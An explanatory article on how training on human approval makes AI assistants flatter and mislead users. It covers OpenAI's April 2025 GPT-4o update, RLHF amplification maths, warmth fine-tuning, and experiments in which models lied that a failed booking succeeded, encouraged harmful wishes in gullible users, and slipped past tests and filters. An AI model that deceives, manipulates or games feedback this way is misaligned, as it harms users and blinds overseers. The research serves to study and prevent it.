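# How AI systems without harmful intent mislead and persuade users who over-trust them

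## What does it mean for an AI system to mislead people without meaning harm?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and many people now ask them for advice. An assistant can leave its user with false beliefs even when nobody built, trained or told it to do harm. Suppose a woman who wants to open a bakery asks an assistant for an opinion on her business plan, which assumes three hundred customers a day from the first week and leaves out the cost of staff. The assistant tells her the plan is strong, compliments her eye for detail and suggests a better name for the loyalty card, and she then signs the lease.

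Nobody set out to fool her, and the company behind the assistant would presumably have preferred her to hear about the staff costs. The training is enough to explain what happened, because encouraging answers scored higher than discouraging ones. "Benign misalignment" is a useful label, though not a settled term, for cases where the objective that developers trained a system on departs from its users' interest without anyone having meant harm. "Benign" refers only to the lack of bad intent, and the lease is still as binding as it would be after a fraud.

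### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pre-training, in which they train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or to get them right. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

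People cannot read millions of answers, so developers ask them to judge a limited number, often by choosing the better of two replies to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and then scores new answers in the raters' place. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Companies also use other signals, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to reward: correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules, and whether users like the answer.

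Every such score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. A rating records how good an answer looked when someone read it, but the bakery owner needs an answer that will still look good in a year. Usually the answer people rate highly is also the one that helps, as with a correct conversion from grams to ounces, which is why the method produces useful assistants. The two differ when the truth is unwelcome and the rater has no quick way to check the answer.

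OpenAI ran into this gap on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before launch, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and only some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch based on the users' response, then began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

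OpenAI's rules for its models explicitly discouraged this behaviour, so the episode is a very clear real example of benign misalignment. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI made several changes at once, including new handling of memory and fresher data, and offered its explanation as an early assessment. The clicks probably contributed, but the company's account does not establish how much.

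### Telling a mistake from a learned habit or a plan

Three different processes could have produced the same reply, and the bakery owner can't tell which one did. The assistant may have made a mistake because its training text contained little about what bakeries pay their staff. Training may have made it prone to praise because praise scored well. Or it may have deliberately given her a false belief as a step towards another goal.

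*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses game transcripts to show planned deception by CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it there, and then told Germany that the attack could begin. The promise to England makes sense only as part of a scheme, whereas a history of higher scores for cheerful answers is enough to explain the bakery reply.

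Mistakes and learned habits are harder to separate, but comparing the assistant's errors with what users hope to hear can help distinguish them. Random mistakes include both praise for weak plans and unfair criticism of good ones, and over many conversations they are uncorrelated with the user's hopes. If training has rewarded flattery, the assistant's verdict rises relative to the plan's real merit as the user hopes for a more favourable one.

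A consistent slant in a system's errors proves little by itself, because honest errors can be slanted too. Park and colleagues cite the finding that language models often repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. Users get that wrong answer whatever they hope to hear, because the myth is common in the text the models learned from. A slant that changes to suit the user is stronger evidence. If the assistant praises a bakery plan when the user presents it as her own but criticizes the same plan when she presents it as a rival's, ignorance of bakeries cannot explain the difference. The habit might still come from pre-training, since human writing is full of polite agreement. Finding out would require comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning.

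*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) takes a similar precaution in its experiments. It counts a model's agreement with a wrong claim as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question. This works well for factual questions with known answers, but flattery is much harder to prove when users ask about business plans, poems or family quarrels, because there is no answer key.

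*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) proposes three signs that a false output has become something like a strategy: it becomes more likely the more it is rewarded, it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and it measurably changes what people believe and do. An invented reference that happens to impress one user would not meet these criteria, and the paper classes it as an error with an incidental benefit. But if that user clicks thumbs-up and the rating is used in the next round of training, the model becomes a little more likely to invent another reference, and the error can become a habit in the next version.

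### The dispute over intent

Whether the bakery reply counts as deception depends on the definition. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen (2025) defines deception as a model's capability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user". CICERO's promise to England fits this definition, but the bakery reply does not. The talk would still cover the reply, because it treats persuasion and the encouragement of social attachment as separate routes of influence. This strict definition is close to everyday speech and to most philosophical accounts, in which a deceiver means to deceive. However, evidence of intent is hard to find. Some researchers read a model's written-out reasoning as a record of its intentions, but as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody knows how far that text reflects what produced the answer.

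Park and colleagues do not require intent. They say a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than truth, and they count sycophancy as an example. This definition excludes one-off confabulation. They give two replies to the objection that a machine without beliefs or desires cannot deceive. First, many philosophers hold that having a belief or a goal is a matter of functioning in the right way, so some AI systems may well have them. Second, even if AI systems have neither, users' false beliefs match what training promoted too regularly to be a coincidence. People who think a chatbot only plays roles still have to ask whether it is playing a deceptive one.

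The second step is stronger because it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. The definition's drawback is its breadth, since Park and colleagues also count imitation as deception, because a model trained to copy text pursues something other than truth. By that standard, repeating the knuckle-cracking myth is deception, even though it doesn't please a particular user or help the model win a game. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses an even broader definition, applying "deceptive behaviour" to any output that reliably misleads, even when the cause is just an inaccurate picture of the world.

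Chen and colleagues try to tighten the behavioural approach by borrowing from the study of animal signals. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This excludes the knuckle myth, since the model has no more accurate belief for its answer to contradict. But it also reintroduces mental states, because someone now has to establish what the sender "believes". The neutral question from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is a workable substitute. If the assistant points out the missing staff costs when a stranger submits the plan but not when the proud owner does, the difference between the two answers can be used in place of a belief.

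A third group of scholars looks beyond individual false statements. Simone Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, uses "banal deception" to mean illusions that are part of how a medium normally works. Cinema makes still pictures appear to move, voice assistants sound human, and ChatGPT's replies appear word by word, as though somebody were typing. Users take an active part by responding socially to what they know is software, often to their own benefit, because a familiar voice makes a tool easier to live with. Natale argues against relying on intent to identify this kind of deception, because outsiders can rarely trace a design feature to anyone's decision and algorithms have no clear intentions of their own. Banal deception can still be harmful, and it is harder to notice because it is ordinary.

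Natale's account includes the bakery owner's own part in being misled, which the other definitions miss. She wanted the plan to be good, and the friendly tone made it easy for her to hear a considered judgement. However, the idea is very loose as a way of sorting cases. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied it in a survey of 220 people about ChatGPT. The forms of deception that participants most often reported, from categories the researchers had drawn up beforehand, were over-simplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%). Calling an outdated opening time deception leaves no separate word for an answer that shifts towards what the listener wants to hear.

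The choice of definition affects which remedies people try. Better data and better-calibrated confidence help prevent honest error, and searching for hidden plans makes sense if such plans exist. Neither would have helped the bakery owner much, since her assistant may have had all the facts it needed and no plan. Her case calls for changing what training rewards. The most useful definition for unplanned misleading is therefore a narrower version of Park and colleagues', under which a system deceives when it systematically produces false beliefs because doing so serves its objective. Researchers can test for that without deciding whether the system has a mind.

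### Flattery, persuasion and manipulation

Sycophancy is the form of misleading that training on approval most obviously encourages. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) explains that the word, which comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to show", came to imply calculated insincerity for personal gain. AI researchers still use the word, but mostly without implying calculation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as a tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

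That definition is too narrow to cover the bakery owner, who stated no belief and received a compliment. More broadly, sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. The last clause excludes kindness and agreeing with someone who is right, neither of which is a fault. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) locates the problem where getting along with the user starts to damage the integrity of what the model tells them. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, fairly object that the single word can hide quite different tactics, such as repeating a user's political views back to them and playing on their emotions.

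Persuasion is broader still and covers any way of changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, fairly or unfairly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report from a team led by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, calls the fair kind rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons. Manipulation typically bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. An assistant that gets someone to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart persuades rationally. The report contrasts this with a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement, which might withhold the risks of over-exercise or exploit users' worries about their bodies until they injure themselves. Its developers need not have intended any of this. The report lists a badly specified objective as one source of manipulation, alongside personalisation that builds trust and designs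 that keep people engaged.

It is easy to cross the line between the two without noticing. Suppose the assistant backs its praise of the bakery with four bullet points about strengths that the plan does not have. The owner weighs them carefully and reaches the wrong conclusion. Her reasoning rests on what Gabriel and colleagues call "merely apparent reasons", and they doubt that this is rational persuasion. Assistants write fluent arguments for almost anything, so they can make a plausible case for a verdict that the reward favoured.

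The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the EU's AI Act, quoted in the report, prohibit certain manipulative techniques "with the objective to or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour, so a technique can meet that part of the test without any intent to distort behaviour. But the same passage refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it is not clear that flattery nobody chose would qualify.

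### Trust in ability and trust in aims

These influences have little effect on a user who does not trust the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what people expect of it. Alignment trust is the belief that it means well by its users and acts in line with their interests and values. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) develop the distinction and extend it to the companies behind the assistants, whose skill or aims users may also trust.

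Some philosophers think it is a category mistake to talk of trusting a machine's aims, because we rely on things like bridges but trust only beings with motives and commitments. Manzini and colleagues accept that an AI system cannot literally betray anyone, but reply that people still experience the relationship as one of trust, which exposes them to harm. This trust in a system's aims, or alignment trust, can come from feeling, since a friendly, human-like manner suggests goodwill even to people who know they are talking to software. It can also come from inference. For example, someone who asks an assistant about a rash may expect it to have the commitment to patients' health that professional duty demands of a doctor.

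Either kind of trust can be misplaced. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that developers fine-tuned on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their ailments. It gives compelling but unsafe advice, which nobody intended. They also imagine a holiday assistant that favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user. The user's trust is misplaced here too, but because of a business decision, so it would be a stretch to call the misalignment benign.

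Benign misalignment does harm mainly through alignment trust. Users can sometimes check competence, because a wrong sum or a dead link is visible, though how often they still overrate it is an empirical question. The system's objective is never visible in this way. The bakery owner would know to discount praise from her mother, who loves her, or from the landlord, who wants a tenant. She doesn't discount the assistant's praise because, as far as she can see, it has no stake in her plan. Its skill adds to her trust, since a program that has just tidied her spreadsheet seems qualified to judge her business. So does its flattery, which is easy to mistake for goodwill. She could test the assistant by pasting the plan in again as a competitor's and comparing the two verdicts, but she has little reason to try if she believes it is on her side.

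## Why does training on human approval reward telling people what they want to hear?

An assistant trained on approval will praise a weak business plan if praise wins approval. Several large sets of training ratings are public, so researchers can check how often raters choose the agreeable answer. The preference they find for agreeable answers is usually small, which raises the question of how it could produce assistants that flatter as much as they do.

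### What raters choose

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants. The study begins by showing that five assistants of the time shifted their answers to suit the user. They judged the same argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user expressed doubt. Those models are obsolete, but the study's analysis of the ratings is still relevant.

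The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature, with the others held fixed, changed the chance that a rater would pick a reply. No feature changed it by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to pick a reply, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

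Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who held each one. The sycophantic replies were very polished, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time, but that comparison favored the sycophantic replies because they were persuasive paragraphs and the corrections gave no explanation. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

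Crowd workers who did the same comparison without internet access tended to pick the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the people who held the false belief, so their mistakes probably came more from trouble telling good arguments from bad ones than from pleasure at hearing their own view confirmed. Models can learn to exploit that trouble too.

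Later work seems to weaken the case against the ratings. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate agreement with users who were wrong from agreement with users who were right in three datasets. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters picked the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two replies agreed with the user equally. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture differing values.

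Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and models therefore learn it. They also point out that if most users in the data are right, agreement earns high ratings for good reasons, but a model trained on those ratings may learn to agree with users who are wrong. They did not train a model on the data to test this.

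### How a small tilt becomes a large one

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

Training first turns choices into scores. Developers commonly assume that the chance of raters choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). If P is the share of raters who choose A, then

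reward of A − reward of B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

An even split gives a difference of zero, and a split of 55 to 45 gives 0.20.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that earns high rewards, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

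where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty and strong pressure to score well. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.)

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can give either an agreeable wrong answer or a correct one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model gives the agreeable answer 40% of the time before reinforcement learning. Raters choose that answer over the correct one 55% of the time, so the reward gap is 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model then gives it about 83% of the time. With β at 0.05, the model gives it 97% of the time.

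| Raters who choose the agreeable answer | How often the model gives it before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| 45% | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| 55% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

The raters only slightly prefer the wrong answer, but the trained model strongly favours it, because training pushes towards the higher-scoring answer instead of copying the raters' mix of choices. If raters slightly prefer the correct answer, the same effect makes the model strongly favour that one, as in the second row. The last row shows that a model that rarely gives the wrong answer to begin with is partly protected, though strong training pressure weakens that protection.

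Real models have countless possible answers, so Shapira and colleagues state the condition more generally. Let A be 1 when an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it does not. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(reward / β)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the answers the starting model would give. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than correcting ones. Under weak pressure this reduces to a comparison of mean rewards: agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong pressure the top scorers dominate, so a few brilliantly written flattering answers can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average.

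The mean reward gap depends on the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Lopsided results count for far more in that average than in a tally of votes. Suppose a model gives ten different corrections equally often, and raters compare each with the same agreeing answer. Nine of the corrections are weak and lose 60 to 40, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99 times out of 100. The agreeing answer gets 54% of all the votes, but the corrections have the higher average reward, so training moves the model towards correcting users. Counts of wins and losses, like those in the Meta study, are therefore not enough to show whether training will make a model agree more or correct more.

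Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a different model write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

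So the reward models favoured correction on most questions, and whether a whole system becomes more sycophantic depends on the mix of questions and the size of the gaps. That may be why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising more strongly for Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. In the one full comparison that Shapira and colleagues report, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

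The mathematics assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither. Real reward models also make systematic errors that could change the result. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement as a fix, but do not test it in the paper. Their theory also does not explain why raters favour agreement. They conjecture that people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, as happens when users click a thumbs-up button.

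### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year before the episode, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, each combining many small changes that its engineers had tested separately. The April changes had each looked beneficial on their own. Adding a signal from users' clicks also seemed reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but OpenAI later acknowledged that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

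OpenAI trains on a weighted combination of reward signals, so adding a new signal reduces the influence of the existing ones. If the main signal scores flattering answers below candid ones and the clicks score them above, enough weight on the clicks will give flattering answers the higher overall reward. In the formal account, that is enough for training to start favoring flattery. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this, but outsiders cannot check it because the company did not give the weights.

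The new handling of memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test. Putting a short profile of the user directly before a question increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models they tried, by 7 percentage points on average. Their users were synthetic, and the profiles may have been more explicit than an assistant's memory.

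None of OpenAI's checks before launch measured sycophancy. Its standard tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The remaining quantitative check was an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their clicks, preferences and usage with everyone else's. This test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, and the new model had just received extra training on approval.

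According to OpenAI, the staff who try out each model by hand did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite their unease and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Journalists heard a less flattering account. The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, cites four employees who recalled that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back every day. In a summary of the same reporting, The Decoder adds that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management released it anyway for the sake of engagement. The two accounts differ on whether anyone identified the problem before the release. If the employees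 are right, better tests alone would not have prevented the release, because staff had already warned the company.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Fully restoring the previous version took about another day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

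Many users still liked GPT-4o's manner. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, some protested, partly because they found its replacement cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

### Warmth as a second source

Developers have good commercial reasons to make assistants warm, and they can do it without collecting any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what else changes when a model is made warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer. The instructions, printed in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while leaving every factual detail unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned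 five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, from starting rates of between 4% and 35%. What the user said alongside the question made a difference:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
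|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The average for the question alone is below that range, and the averages for sadness and wrong beliefs are near its lower end.

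Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, but four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did so in mathematics. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. In the most convincing check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. Their error rates stayed about the same or fell, by as much as 13 points in some conditions. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

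The rewriting was meant to keep the facts intact, so the models were not copying errors from the new replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing, where people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and that training a model to be warmer therefore also makes it more accommodating. Earlier rounds of rating may also have already taught the models to put harmony before accuracy. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all five models had already been through a company's post-training. It also relied on questions with clear answers, and messages that combine a factual question with an expression of sadness may be rare in practice.

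### How much comes from earlier training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that training on human approval is not the only cause. Testing this properly requires copies of a model saved after each stage of training. The big companies do not release these, so researchers have turned to smaller open models.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three such families through training and measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or flattered someone who asked for personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of what it would be after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four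 of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one family, Tülu 3, the score for personal advice rose from 48% to 75% during supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed. A final stage that rewards answers a computer can verify produced the largest late increase, raising how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions by 11.7 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples is more to blame than users' preferences. They acknowledge one large gap in their evidence, which is that bigger models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of those examples. A preference for agreement could have passed from human raters to a commercial model, and then into the example answers used to train an open one.

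Other measurements of the same models show the opposite. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the preference stage. But the increase did not come directly from human raters either. GPT had judged some of the training pairs, and how much sycophancy a model picked up depended on how much more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was than the one that wrote the rejected answers.

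Replacing human judges with AI does not necessarily prevent this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 qualities, a small model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite quality. The researchers had chosen those 20 because they expected them to increase inappropriate agreement. Among randomly chosen qualities, some increased it and others reduced it.

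Some of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the question itself contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models fresh from pre-training shifted towards B, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Models seem to learn this deference from ordinary text, in which a claim about the answer is often a useful clue. They may learn it early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work on an earlier OLMo model that dates it to the first few billion words or word fragments of pre-training.

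Models' habit of backing down when challenged seems to develop after pre-training. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. If the user also named an alternative, most released models switched almost regardless of how sure they had been. In the two model families where the researchers could check, the habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and in one of them preference training reduced it. The models were of modest size and answered with a single letter, so the pattern may not hold for long replies or for models that reason before answering.

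In Shapira and colleagues' equation, reinforcement learning multiplies the probabilities that the starting model already gives to its replies. Agreeable replies therefore come from pre-training and example answers, and the reward determines whether they become more common. It is still unknown how much each stage matters in a commercial assistant. The open models are a poor guide to GPT-4o in particular, because OLMo 3's preference data came from AI judges and comparisons between models, whereas OpenAI added clicks from the people the model was talking to.

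## What do models learn when the people rating them can be fooled?

Raters who mildly prefer agreement can still recognise a good answer. But some raters can't tell whether an answer is true, or are given harmful advice that feels supportive when they rate it. A model can then earn a better rating by misleading or harming the rater. Feedback with this weakness is "gameable". Two research groups trained models on gameable feedback in 2024 to find out what the models would learn, and other groups did similar work in 2025.

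### The failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a model help a user book a flight. The model's booking tool returned an error, but the user could see only the chat. Before further training, the model generally admitted that something had gone wrong. After a few rounds of training on users' ratings, it often told the user that the booking had gone through.

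The users in this experiment were also language models. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and in most settings another copy of it played the user. In each round, the assistant talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and treated them as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then used a training method called KTO to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, and the updated model went into the next round. KTO suits this data because it needs only a verdict on a single reply, which a thumbs button provides, rather than a comparison between two.

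Nobody told the model to deceive users. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about an error, so replies that hid the error had an advantage. Sometimes the model claimed the booking had succeeded. Other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, perhaps by asking for more details, or it cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

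The speed of the change surprised the researchers, because KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-scoring replies went against the model's safety training. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, a model that rarely gives a bad answer is partly protected from learning to give it. Repeated rounds of training gradually remove that protection, because each round starts with a model that is slightly more likely to give the rewarded answer.

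Williams and colleagues built three other settings in the same way, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Not hearing about an error | To report success, avoid the subject or put the user off the trip |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and even advise on carrying it out |
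| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The booking setting is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't depend on anyone being foolish. A sensible person who can't see the tool would also be pleased by a false confirmation, and might not discover the problem until they reached the airport. The advice setting is less convincing because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the rest of the conversation more generously, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

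### Picking out the gullible

Most people who tell a therapist that they want to start drinking again probably don't want to be encouraged, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The model could read background notes on each user. Some users' notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions, and they rewarded sound advice.

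Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly. When the researchers gave it two users who differed only in the character traits that marked one as gullible, it behaved harmfully with that user and well with the other. The model could also use other differences between the two groups to identify gullible users, even when the notes didn't say outright that they were gullible.

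A simplified example shows why a minority this small is enough. Suppose that out of 100 users, two reward encouragement and 98 reward honesty. A model that is honest with everyone pleases 98, and one that encourages everyone pleases two. To please all 100, the model has to tell the two groups apart and respond to each differently. Ordinary personalization works the same way, and it is useful when users differ in something like whether they prefer short answers.

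This possibility makes feedback from users riskier in one respect than feedback from paid raters. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. With a user, it has the conversation, and perhaps a stored memory of earlier ones, which may reveal that person's particular weaknesses.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. The researchers tested their trained models with two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language. Scores often hardly moved, even for models trained entirely on gullible users, and when 2% of users were gullible, the difference from the original model disappeared. The test questions didn't suggest a gullible therapy patient, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. A developer could look for it in conversations like those used in training, but outsiders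 don't have those conversations.

The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The model hardly ever reconsidered. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's notes. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for a conclusion one already favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found the same kind of reasoning in models that wrote out their reasoning throughout training, both on safety-related subjects and on others.

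The ratings are enough to explain the behaviour without assuming that the models planned it. Some of the models' written reasoning explicitly describes manipulating the user, but Williams and colleagues are rightly cautious about treating this as evidence of a plan.

### Why the safeguards backfired

To try to prevent harmful behavior, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data. The therapy model remained almost as harmful as before, but its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the precaution had worked.

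The safety examples probably failed for the same reason as the tests. The model learned from the examples to behave well in similar situations, but it kept learning from the ratings what to say to gullible patients.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version they tried worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which a judge can easily recognise and the customer will eventually discover. A remark about the weather in New York looks innocent, and the customer may never learn that the tool had failed.

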